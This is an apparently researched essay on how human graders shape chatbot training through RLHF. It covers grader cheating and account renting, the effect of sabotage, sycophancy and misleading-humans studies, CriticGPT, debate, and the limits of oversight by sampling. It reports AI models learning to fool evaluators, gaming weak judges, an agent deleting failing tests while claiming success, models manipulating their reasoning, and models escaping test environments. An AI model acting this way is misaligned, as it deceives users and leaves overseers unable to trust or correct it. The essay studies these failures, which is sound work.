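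Checkers on these projects have to spot AI use by reading, because their instructions forbid AI-text detectors such as GPTZero as unreliable. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots (perhaps too many dashes) and work finished suspiciously fast, and must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue. When unsure, they can post an example in a Slack channel and ask whether AI wrote it, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

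That caution is sensible, because even a fairly good checker could wrongly flag many honest graders. Suppose 5% of graders use AI, and a checker flags 80% of them and 5% of the honest graders. Among 1,000 graders, the checker would flag 40 who used AI and about 48 who didn't.

The best-known estimate of how common the habit is comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33–46% had used a language model. Only 44 workers took part, and writing a summary gives people more reason to cheat than picking the better of two responses. But Project Lily's graders also have to write summaries and reasons, and chatbots have become much better at both since then.

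AI grades aren't necessarily bad, but a company that paid for human judgement and unknowingly got AI grades doesn't know which model produced them or what instructions it followed. If many graders ask the same chatbot, they also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a third of graders use a chatbot that is as accurate as they are and gives the same verdict 90% of the time when two people ask. The agreement rate would rise from 73% to about 75% without any gain in accuracy, and the company might think its graders had improved.

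Sabotage is rarer, as far as anyone knows. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose responses at random or purposely picked the worst one to damage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also grading.

Arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. Suppose 5% of graders always reverse their verdict. Each of them is right only 16% of the time, so average accuracy falls from 84% to about 81%:

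0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16 ≈ 0.81

If those graders chose at random instead, average accuracy would fall only to 82%. A majority of three would be right 90% of the time instead of 93%. In a reward model, the gap between the scores of the better and worse responses would shrink from about 1.7 to 1.4, but the better one would still score higher. The danger is greater in a small specialist project. If half the graders on a set of questions about Hungarian tax law reversed their verdicts, average accuracy would be 50%, and the grades would contain no information about which response was better.

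The person grading may also not be the person the platform tested. AlgorithmWatch explains that Outlier pays more in rich countries, which makes accounts registered there valuable to people elsewhere. A reporter posing as a Spanish resident met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account in the resident's name. The man got around Outlier's location checks with a residential proxy, a service that makes a connection appear to come from an ordinary home. He claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work every day. The reporter ended the experiment when Outlier asked for photo identification.

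Other accounts are rented. Under a different false name, the reporters advertised for people to work on an Outlier account for 40% of the earnings. One applicant said he already got 50% from the owner of a Canadian account. Another said he ran a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters couldn't verify everything they were told, and some people in the market steal from buyers. One seller took $100, demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour and investigates suspicious accounts.

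A rented account doesn't necessarily produce bad grades. The man using the Canadian account said he had experience in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and that people who submit poor work lose their accounts. But the platform tested someone else, and grading a reply to a Canadian user may require local knowledge that he lacks. If one person uses several accounts, a company that pays for three independent grades could also get all three from the same person.

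### Quality controls

Companies can hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary tasks. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which describes the training of a video generator, used 5% of its comparisons as tests and discarded data from anyone who failed them. Someone who clicks at random on two-way comparisons has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests. But if one task in 20 is a test, ten tests require 200 tasks, or about 67 hours of work at 20 minutes a task. If honest graders get 3% of test questions wrong, about a quarter of them will fail at least one of ten, so a rule that allows no mistakes would remove many good graders.

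Test questions usually need obvious answers, which limits what they can detect. They catch people who aren't reading, but the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study passed such checks and still trusted mistakes that were stated confidently. A grader who copies every task into a chatbot would probably pass too. Test questions also can't check judgments that have no correct answer, such as whether the reply to the necklace question should be 53 words long or 356.

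Grading each comparison three times reduces random mistakes but costs three times as much as grading it once. A company might do better to collect one grade on each of three different comparisons, because a reward model already averages over similar cases. Repeated grading is more useful for finding where people disagree. The Meta team had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts for this purpose, although most of its comparisons had fewer graders.

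Checkers can find mistakes and send work back. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed each grade, and agreement on helpfulness (kappa) rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of this increase probably came from correcting real errors, but kappa would also rise if graders learned to adopt the checkers' tastes.

The company managing the graders may influence their verdicts. In Nvidia's 2025 dataset, graders from Scale AI often called one response clearly better, while those from Translated, another supplier, more often called one only slightly better. Wang and colleagues, who noticed this pattern, suggest that Scale may train its graders, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. But the two groups judged different kinds of prompts, which could also explain the difference.

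A company can also give more weight to its better graders. If graders make independent mistakes and a grader is right with probability p, the ideal weight for that person's vote is:

weight = log[p / (1 − p)]

With natural logarithms, a grader who is right 84% of the time gets a weight of about 1.7, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the better grader can outvote two of the others. Someone who chooses at random gets zero. A saboteur who is right 16% of the time gets −1.7, so the company can reverse the vote and use it, and the saboteur would have to be less consistent to do more damage.

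To use this formula, the company needs to know how accurate each grader is. It can estimate this from test questions or from how often the grader agrees with others. A common method is to start with the majority verdict on each comparison, estimate each grader's accuracy against those verdicts, recalculate the verdicts with the new weights, and repeat until the results stop changing much.

Giving more weight to graders who agree with the others can reduce the influence of the best grader. Suppose nine graders accept the 14-day deadline in the reply to the tenant, while the tenth looks up the law, finds the deadline is wrong and gives the reply a lower grade. The calculation counts this as the tenth grader's mistake and gives their later votes less weight. Test questions with answers from a housing lawyer could correct this, but only if the company realises that it needs to test graders on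 legal deadlines.

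## What happens when a grader cannot tell a good answer from a bad one?

A grader who doesn't know the legal deadline for returning a deposit can judge only whether a response about it sounds right. Training makes a chatbot repeat whatever earned approval, so it may learn to sound right more often without becoming more accurate. Random grading errors would do little harm because they would only add some noise to the grades.

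### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Graders approve some wrong answers because they lack the time or knowledge to check them.
2. The reward model learns to predict approval, so it gives high scores to the kinds of wrong answer that fool graders.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are correct or only seem correct.
4. Answers that fool the reward model also fool people. Approval rises faster than correctness, and people accept more wrong answers than they did before training.

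Suppose a chatbot gets half its questions right, and graders approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Overall, they approve 60% of its answers. The chatbot could raise this to 70% by getting three-quarters of the questions right. It could also reach 70% by making just as many mistakes but presenting them well enough that graders approve 60% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, and on questions the chatbot can't answer correctly, only better presentation will raise its approval rate.

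Research on over-optimisation has shown that a chatbot's reward can rise while its answers get worse. The company can fix this if people can see the decline, as when an engineer reads twenty rambling answers and knows that something is wrong. But if the answers fool people too, the engineer may conclude that the chatbot has improved.

### Sycophancy in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether people and reward models favour wrong answers that agree with the user. They used 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the workers' choices from these features.

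Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response workers preferred. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance that workers preferred a response by more than about six percentage points. Other things being equal, workers also preferred truthful responses.

Training with a low β can exaggerate graders' preference for agreeable responses, as it can any preference. If 56% of graders choose the more agreeable of two responses that start out equally likely, a chatbot trained with β at 0.1 will eventually give that response about 92% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in preference data carries over to the reward and then to the chatbot's behaviour.

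Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a response that corrected the user's mistake with one that convincingly agreed with it. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher 95% of the time when the correction came without an explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

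Paid workers without internet access also tended to prefer the correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistake, so they weren't being flattered. They probably couldn't tell which response was true.

The evidence that training then increases sycophancy is mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But some forms of sycophancy decreased when the researchers instead generated up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest reward. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

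In another experiment, the researchers told a model to flatter users, generated 4,096 responses to each misconception and had a judge pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses picked by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic. A judge that always preferred truthful responses would have reduced this to about 25%. For many of these misconceptions, then, the reward model picked a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

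To separate sycophancy from justified agreement, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, had an AI grader label both the user's claim and how far each response agreed with it. They examined three datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had used:

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response agreed more | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
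|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Paid workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public voting site | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The two responses agreed with the user equally in the remaining comparisons. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user made a correct factual claim. This weakens the simple explanation that graders teach chatbots to flatter because they like agreement.

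When users made false claims about morals or relationships, however, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. Anthropic's paid workers favoured it by only 3.4, and Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. On such claims, the preference for flattery came mostly from users voting on responses to their own prompts. Paid graders did show a stronger preference for agreeable responses on some contested questions.

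### More convincing, but no more correct

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured what judges preferred. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

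In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a set problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers judged the programs using tests the students didn't see, an average of 34 per problem. In both tasks, they paid more for correct verdicts.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This was meant to imitate the students, who had written only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot.

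| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, specialised reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' mistakes before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' mistakes after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

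Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in the reading task and 18 in programming. With the specialised reward model, the evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than chance after training. The increases cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's mistakes weren't simply on harder questions.

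The evaluators also kept up their effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Before RLHF, the reading model's mistakes were often easy to spot because it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programming model's mistakes also became harder to find, because its code was harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests that people wrote. One faulty program passed all its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the hidden ones. The program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, yet its fault was easier to see.

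When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model's answers improved, and the remaining mistakes misled people much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### Did the experiment exaggerate the effect?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this study. The researchers became suspicious when their trained models answered about 98% of the reading questions with the same letter, always A or always B. In the code, they found that the training program cut off each passage after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage.

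A model can't learn to give an answer that isn't in its input, and a reward model without the passage can reward only how well an answer is argued. The training therefore left almost no way to improve except by becoming more persuasive. The programming task had a milder version of this problem because about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. Solutions were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that students struggled to read.

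Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, gave both models the full passage, and let the language model reason before answering. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the new model but kept the old cuts to the passage, accuracy stayed near chance (50%), which suggests that access to the full passage made most of the difference.

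Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The team argued that cutting long texts short is common because many companies can't afford to train on them in full. It also said it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real graders, who don't have time to check a long document.

The second point has some merit, but the original paper didn't mention either restriction and presented the set-up as standard practice. A company that wanted correct answers would try to show the model the material it needed. The critics are right that the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, and the effects it found are probably larger than those of ordinary RLHF.

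But the critique doesn't refute the argument. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, without the human evaluators. Their improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether people found those answers more convincing than before. Wen's human results also still apply in the narrower case where the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't detect a wrong one. A chatbot is in roughly this position when it answers a question about an obscure housing law and the grader doesn't know that law.

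A similar objection applies to the time limits. Three minutes is very little for a long passage, and the people who set the correct answers had no time limit. Someone with an hour would presumably have caught more of the invented evidence, but nobody has repeated the experiment with more time, so the size of this effect is unknown. Real graders work under limits too, though Outlier's workers described having about twenty minutes. Extra time would not solve the problem entirely, since experienced programmers in an OpenAI experiment on AI critics spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code and still missed many serious bugs.

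Later work that is not known to have these flaws supports parts of the argument. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learning mathematics from a weaker AI judge's verdicts soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its performance on the task suffered. Because the judge was a model, this is evidence about weak judges in general and not about people. The GPT-4o episode remains the best-known case in a released product, but OpenAI blamed a signal that came from users, not paid graders.

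### Hiring specialists

The obvious remedy is to find graders who know the subject. This lets a company judge a wider range of work, but only within the limits of those graders' knowledge, and it slows grading.

Specialists don't necessarily agree more than other graders. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, had people from the relevant occupation rank finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed slightly more often, but on easier material. Experts can reasonably disagree about which faults matter most in a whole report or spreadsheet.

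Narrower questions seem to produce more agreement:

| What the experts judged | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Which piece of professional work was better | 71% |
| Whether a chatbot's medical response met a written criterion | 77.5% |
| Whether an answer to a clinical question was correct | 84.1% |
| Whether professional work met a narrow factual, numerical or structural requirement | 99.8% |

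The second row comes from Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, and counts only cases in which every doctor gave the same verdict. The third comes from ten doctors in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), and the last from *MKA* (2026). The tasks also differ in other ways, and *MKA* deliberately selected substantive requirements. The trend suggests, but doesn't prove, that narrowing a question produces agreement.

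Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed more than 60,000 verdicts from 186 doctors to find out why doctors disagree. Differences in individual doctors' leniency explained very little. Doctors usually agreed on responses that were clearly good or clearly bad, and split on the borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. If a case omits the patient's age, for example, one doctor may imagine a healthy student and another a frail pensioner, and both may be right about the patient they imagined. Adding context would help only a little, since missing context explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and with real users' chats it would mean showing graders more private information.

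### Dividing a judgement into criteria

A rubric replaces one large judgement with several small ones. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure medicine. A doctor might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 |
| Asks whether the user has kidney disease | 3 |
| Suggests checking with a pharmacist | 2 |
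| Tells the user to stop taking the prescribed medicine | −6 |

The grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, adds up the points and divides by the maximum of 10. A response that explains the effect on blood pressure and recommends a pharmacist but doesn't mention kidneys scores 70%.

A grader can check whether the response asks about kidney disease without knowing why the question matters. The doctor needed to know that only once, when writing the rubric. A rubric can therefore save the specialist's time and help people judge work beyond their own ability. But it covers only what the specialist thought of. If no criterion mentions doses, a response can recommend a dangerous dose and still score 100%.

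Some evidence suggests that AI graders do better when a judgement is split into smaller ones. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an AI grader that used many yes-or-no criteria for health advice agreed with experts much more often than one that made broader judgements (a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.43). In *MKA*, an AI grader working from narrow requirements agreed with experts 96.2% of the time.

Criteria can't remove disagreement when they still require judgement. A grader can answer yes or no to "Gives appropriate advice for the patient's condition", but must still decide what advice is appropriate, which is most of the original problem. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, the choice of criterion explained about 16% of the variation in whether responses passed, but only 4–7% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed.

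A badly chosen rubric can also reward the wrong thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values that might lead an AI judge to favour flattery, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. When they trained a small model, rubrics that emphasised these values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. The researchers had picked these values because they expected trouble, and values chosen at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. On this evidence the risk is modest, but it applies to any grading guide that asks for warmth.

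### AI critics

A grader who can't find a mistake may still recognise it when someone points it out. OpenAI tried to use this with CriticGPT, a model that writes comments on the faults in a chatbot's answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it, mostly on computer code.

The researchers needed answers with known faults, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and checked that an existing AI critic sometimes missed it. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train CriticGPT, much as a company trains a chatbot on grades.

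Contractors from the group that helped train ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and usually spent about fifty minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because their reviews were shorter, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

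CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more imaginary ones, so OpenAI could adjust the balance but couldn't eliminate the problem. Graders lose time checking false complaints, or give wrong grades if they don't check them.

People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and they reported fewer faults that weren't there than CriticGPT did alone. They didn't find more real faults than CriticGPT. They helped mainly by deleting its bad comments, which is useful but rather different from supervising the model.

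The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a grader had marked "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it raised a problem, they asked a person to recheck the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the person decided that the fault substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person regraded "flawless" answers without a critique, they found such a fault only 6% of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT somewhat, because it had picked out the suspicious answers first, and a confident critique may sway a grader. Even so, the gap suggests that ordinary grading misses many faults that people accept as real once they see them.

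That is evidence that people judged work they couldn't have judged alone, not just that they worked faster. But a critic's help is limited, because the person still needs to be able to check the complaint. If the complaint is that a program mishandles an empty list, a programmer can try one, but if it's that a contract clause is unenforceable in Ohio, a grader who isn't a lawyer has only swapped one claim they can't assess for another. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether the improved grades led to a better chatbot, a test that would have been expensive.

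*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps AI judges assess answers to code and logic puzzles. A critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, where the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no real difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Human graders may differ, but surely they also need to check a critic's claims.

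### Help with checking facts

For factual claims, an AI assistant can look up evidence and leave the verdict to the grader. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. People working alone judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% correctly.

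The fact-checker was less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%. Sending only these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Shi and colleagues looked for a similar rule on harder questions but found none that worked reliably. The difference may be because the confidence estimates of DeepMind's fact-checker were unusually good.

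The researchers then tried several ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and quotations worked best. Individual accuracy rose from about 69% to 73%, and people did no worse on sentences the AI had got wrong. With this help and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.

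When more experienced participants later repeated the task, they were right 82.7% of the time without help. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. So the help mostly made up for inexperience at finding evidence. It let new graders correctly judge claims they would otherwise have got wrong, but it didn't make them more accurate than practised graders working alone. In the later rounds, people also completed about the same number of sentences an hour with and without help.

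### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Each debater is supposed to expose the other's mistakes, even if neither is trustworthy, so that the judge doesn't need to know the subject. A grader with no legal training might not know the deadline for returning a deposit, but could follow an argument in which one side quotes the statute and the other can't answer.

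*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test with people. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. In the main debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

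| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser, who argued for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one person judging | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved people's judgement of subjects outside their expertise, but an AI adviser arguing for one side did not. The comparison is a little unfair because the adviser had to argue for the false statement half the time. An adviser that could choose its side might do better. Although debate made judgements more accurate, reading one takes longer than simply answering.

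A single judge who read the debate did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Voting helped more, and it worked without discussion. When people discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate, their accuracy barely changed. In the pooled data, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right three-quarters of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident. A company could use those judgements and send the rest to a specialist.

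Other studies with people had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged disputed factual claims after a debate were right 70.1% of the time. But Jain and colleagues also found that showing their fact-checkers two opposing AI arguments worked significantly less well than showing them the evidence alone. That was a single exchange about sentences the AI was already unsure about, so perhaps neither side had a strong case.

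A weaker model isn't a dependable substitute for the human judge. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Several smaller models also did worse after reading a debate.

All these studies measure whether debate improves a verdict, but not whether verdicts from debates produce a better chatbot. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides early evidence that they can. When a critic argued against the model's mathematical answers, the weak AI judge stayed accurate throughout training. Without the critic, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge. The researchers warn that unless the two sides are carefully balanced, the critic may learn to fool the judge instead. They could also see when the judge was going wrong because a program can check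 mathematical answers, whereas checking advice on a failing marriage would have required a person.

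## How much of a chatbot's behaviour can graders oversee?

Oversight means people finding out what an AI system does and being able to correct it. Someone has to see the behaviour, recognise the fault in it, have the power to correct it, and do so in time. A critic or a debate can help graders who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. But even an obvious fault goes uncorrected if no grader sees the conversation, or if the people who could fix it decide not to.

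### What a small sample shows

OpenAI doesn't publish how many chats its graders read, so this estimate is only an illustration. Cox reported that there were hundreds of graders. If 500 graders each read 30 conversations a day, at about 15 minutes each, they would read 15,000 a day in total.

The total number of conversations is also uncertain. In mid-2025 OpenAI confirmed that users sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to the news site TechRound. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing guide, still lists this as the latest official figure. If conversations average ten prompts each, there are 250 million a day, and the graders read 0.006% of them.

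A fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 would then occur 2,500 times a day, and the graders would meet it about once a week. Other inputs change the result less than one might expect:

| Illustration | Conversations read a day | Share of the total | Times the fault occurs a day | How often graders meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 graders, 250 million conversations | 15,000 | 0.006% | 2,500 | About once a week |
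| 500 graders, 500 million conversations | 15,000 | 0.003% | 5,000 | About once a week |
| 10,000 graders, 250 million conversations | 300,000 | 0.12% | 2,500 | About three times a day |

The second row may now be closer to the truth. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), about twice ChatGPT's weekly number in spring 2025. The third row counts everyone on OpenAI's projects as a reader of users' chats, which probably greatly overstates the number of readers.

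Reading only a tiny percentage of chats hardly limits graders' ability to measure common faults, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size. This is why pollsters can question a thousand people to learn about a whole country. If ChatGPT were condescending in 5% of conversations, graders would read about 750 examples a day, and their estimate would usually fall within 0.4 percentage points of the true rate. That is precise enough to show within a day or two that a new version had raised the rate to 6%. The same applies to rambling answers, stray emojis and misread requests, provided graders recognise them.

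In about a third of weeks, none of the 500 graders would see a fault as rare as one in 100,000. When a grader did see one, it would look like an isolated mistake unless someone connected it with a similar case that another grader had seen a month earlier.

Finding no cases of a fault also proves little. If n randomly chosen conversations contain none, the most that can be said with 95% confidence is that the rate is below about 3/n. For 15,000 conversations, that is one in 5,000, which still allows up to 50,000 cases a day across ChatGPT. That doesn't matter if the fault is an unwanted emoji, but a day's grading that finds no cases offers very little reassurance if the fault is encouraging people to stop taking their medication.

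A company could improve its chances of finding serious faults by giving graders the conversations most likely to contain them. The grades would then no longer show how common each fault was, unless engineers corrected for how they chose the sample.

### Conversations and work that graders never see

Hiring more graders doesn't help oversee conversations that the company leaves out of the sample. OpenAI leaves out chats from personal users who opt out and, by default, from business customers. More than two million businesses use its models, according to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*.

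The missing chats probably differ from the rest, so the graders' estimates may be skewed. A law firm's account will contain more chats about contracts and fewer about break-ups than the average user's, and some people opt out because of what they discuss. If a chatbot gave bad advice about drug doses mainly to nurses on hospital accounts, graders would see few of the bad answers and could still give it excellent grades.

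Besides conversing, some AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, such as writing and running a program. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), a critical blog post, cites OpenAI's claim that its agents do 3.1 days of work for every human day. An agent might end a task with a clear, polite message saying that it has fixed a bug and that all the tests pass. A grader would have to go through its actions, perhaps hundreds of them, to discover that it had deleted the failing tests.

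A much more serious failure happened outside chats in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Grading ChatGPT's replies to users could not have revealed this. Developers instead rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that this method's reliability was "progressively diminishing". One of his reasons, according to The AI Downside, was that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

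### Who can act on a grade

The company writes the grading guide, picks the conversations and owns the results. A grader can give a response a low score, but no published account suggests that graders can change the guide or delay a release. Their scores affect the chatbot only if the company uses them, and even then they are a small part of a very large total.

The guide also determines which faults a grader can report. Microsoft's graders, for example, might have to give a high score to a sexual edit that they thought Copilot should never have made.

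Graders seem to learn little about what happens to their scores. Even the contractor who sabotaged training could only guess at the effect, and graders often don't know which company will use their work.

According to Cox, contractors on OpenAI's projects aren't allowed to speak to the press, so they can't publicise a fault that the company has ignored. There are good reasons for confidentiality, since graders read private conversations and see unreleased products, but the rule also covers information that users would want. Leaked documents, not grades, led to a small correction when OpenAI changed its help page on human access after Cox asked about Project Lily.

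People with far better access have also failed to change OpenAI's decisions. The company released the GPT-4o update although its expert testers thought the model seemed off. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times, describes a more serious case. Months before the models escaped, two employees warned top executives by email about weak security. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

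If executives can disregard their own staff, they can easily disregard a contractor who works for another firm and may lose the project at any time. Making graders employees would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Giving each grader a veto would be a bad idea, though. If each of the 500 raised one serious false alarm a year, the company would face more than one a day. At least one contractor has also admitted to sabotage. A company could instead give graders power as a group by promising not to release a version that scored much worse for sycophancy than the last one. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release. That would give graders some influence if the company counted their scores as evidence of a problem.

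### Whether a correction comes in time

Grading a response doesn't help the user who wrote the prompt, but it can help a company protect later users. This works best before release, when the company can run real prompts through a new version and have graders score the responses. After release, engineers have to notice the low scores, find the cause, and then change the model or withdraw it.

The GPT-4o update took about five days from the start of its release to the end of its withdrawal. In that time, 500 graders working on the new version could have read 75,000 conversations, easily enough to detect a rise in flattery if they recognised it. OpenAI would also have needed to check the results every day and be willing to act on them. But users' complaints reached the company first.

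In five days, the same graders would have expected to see less than one case of the one-in-100,000 fault, though about 12,500 conversations would have contained it.

### Grading as one check among several

A company can reasonably reply that it never meant grading to do all this. OpenAI also uses automatic tests, expert testers and safety monitoring. Graders regularly measure everyday quality, and even though they can't find a murder plot among 250 million conversations, it still makes sense to use them to find condescending answers.

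Several imperfect checks can also be much better than one, provided they miss different faults. If three checks each miss 30% of serious faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 2.7% of those faults get past all three. But OpenAI's standard tests and A/B tests of the GPT-4o update both missed sycophancy, so running both made the company more confident without adding much protection against that fault.

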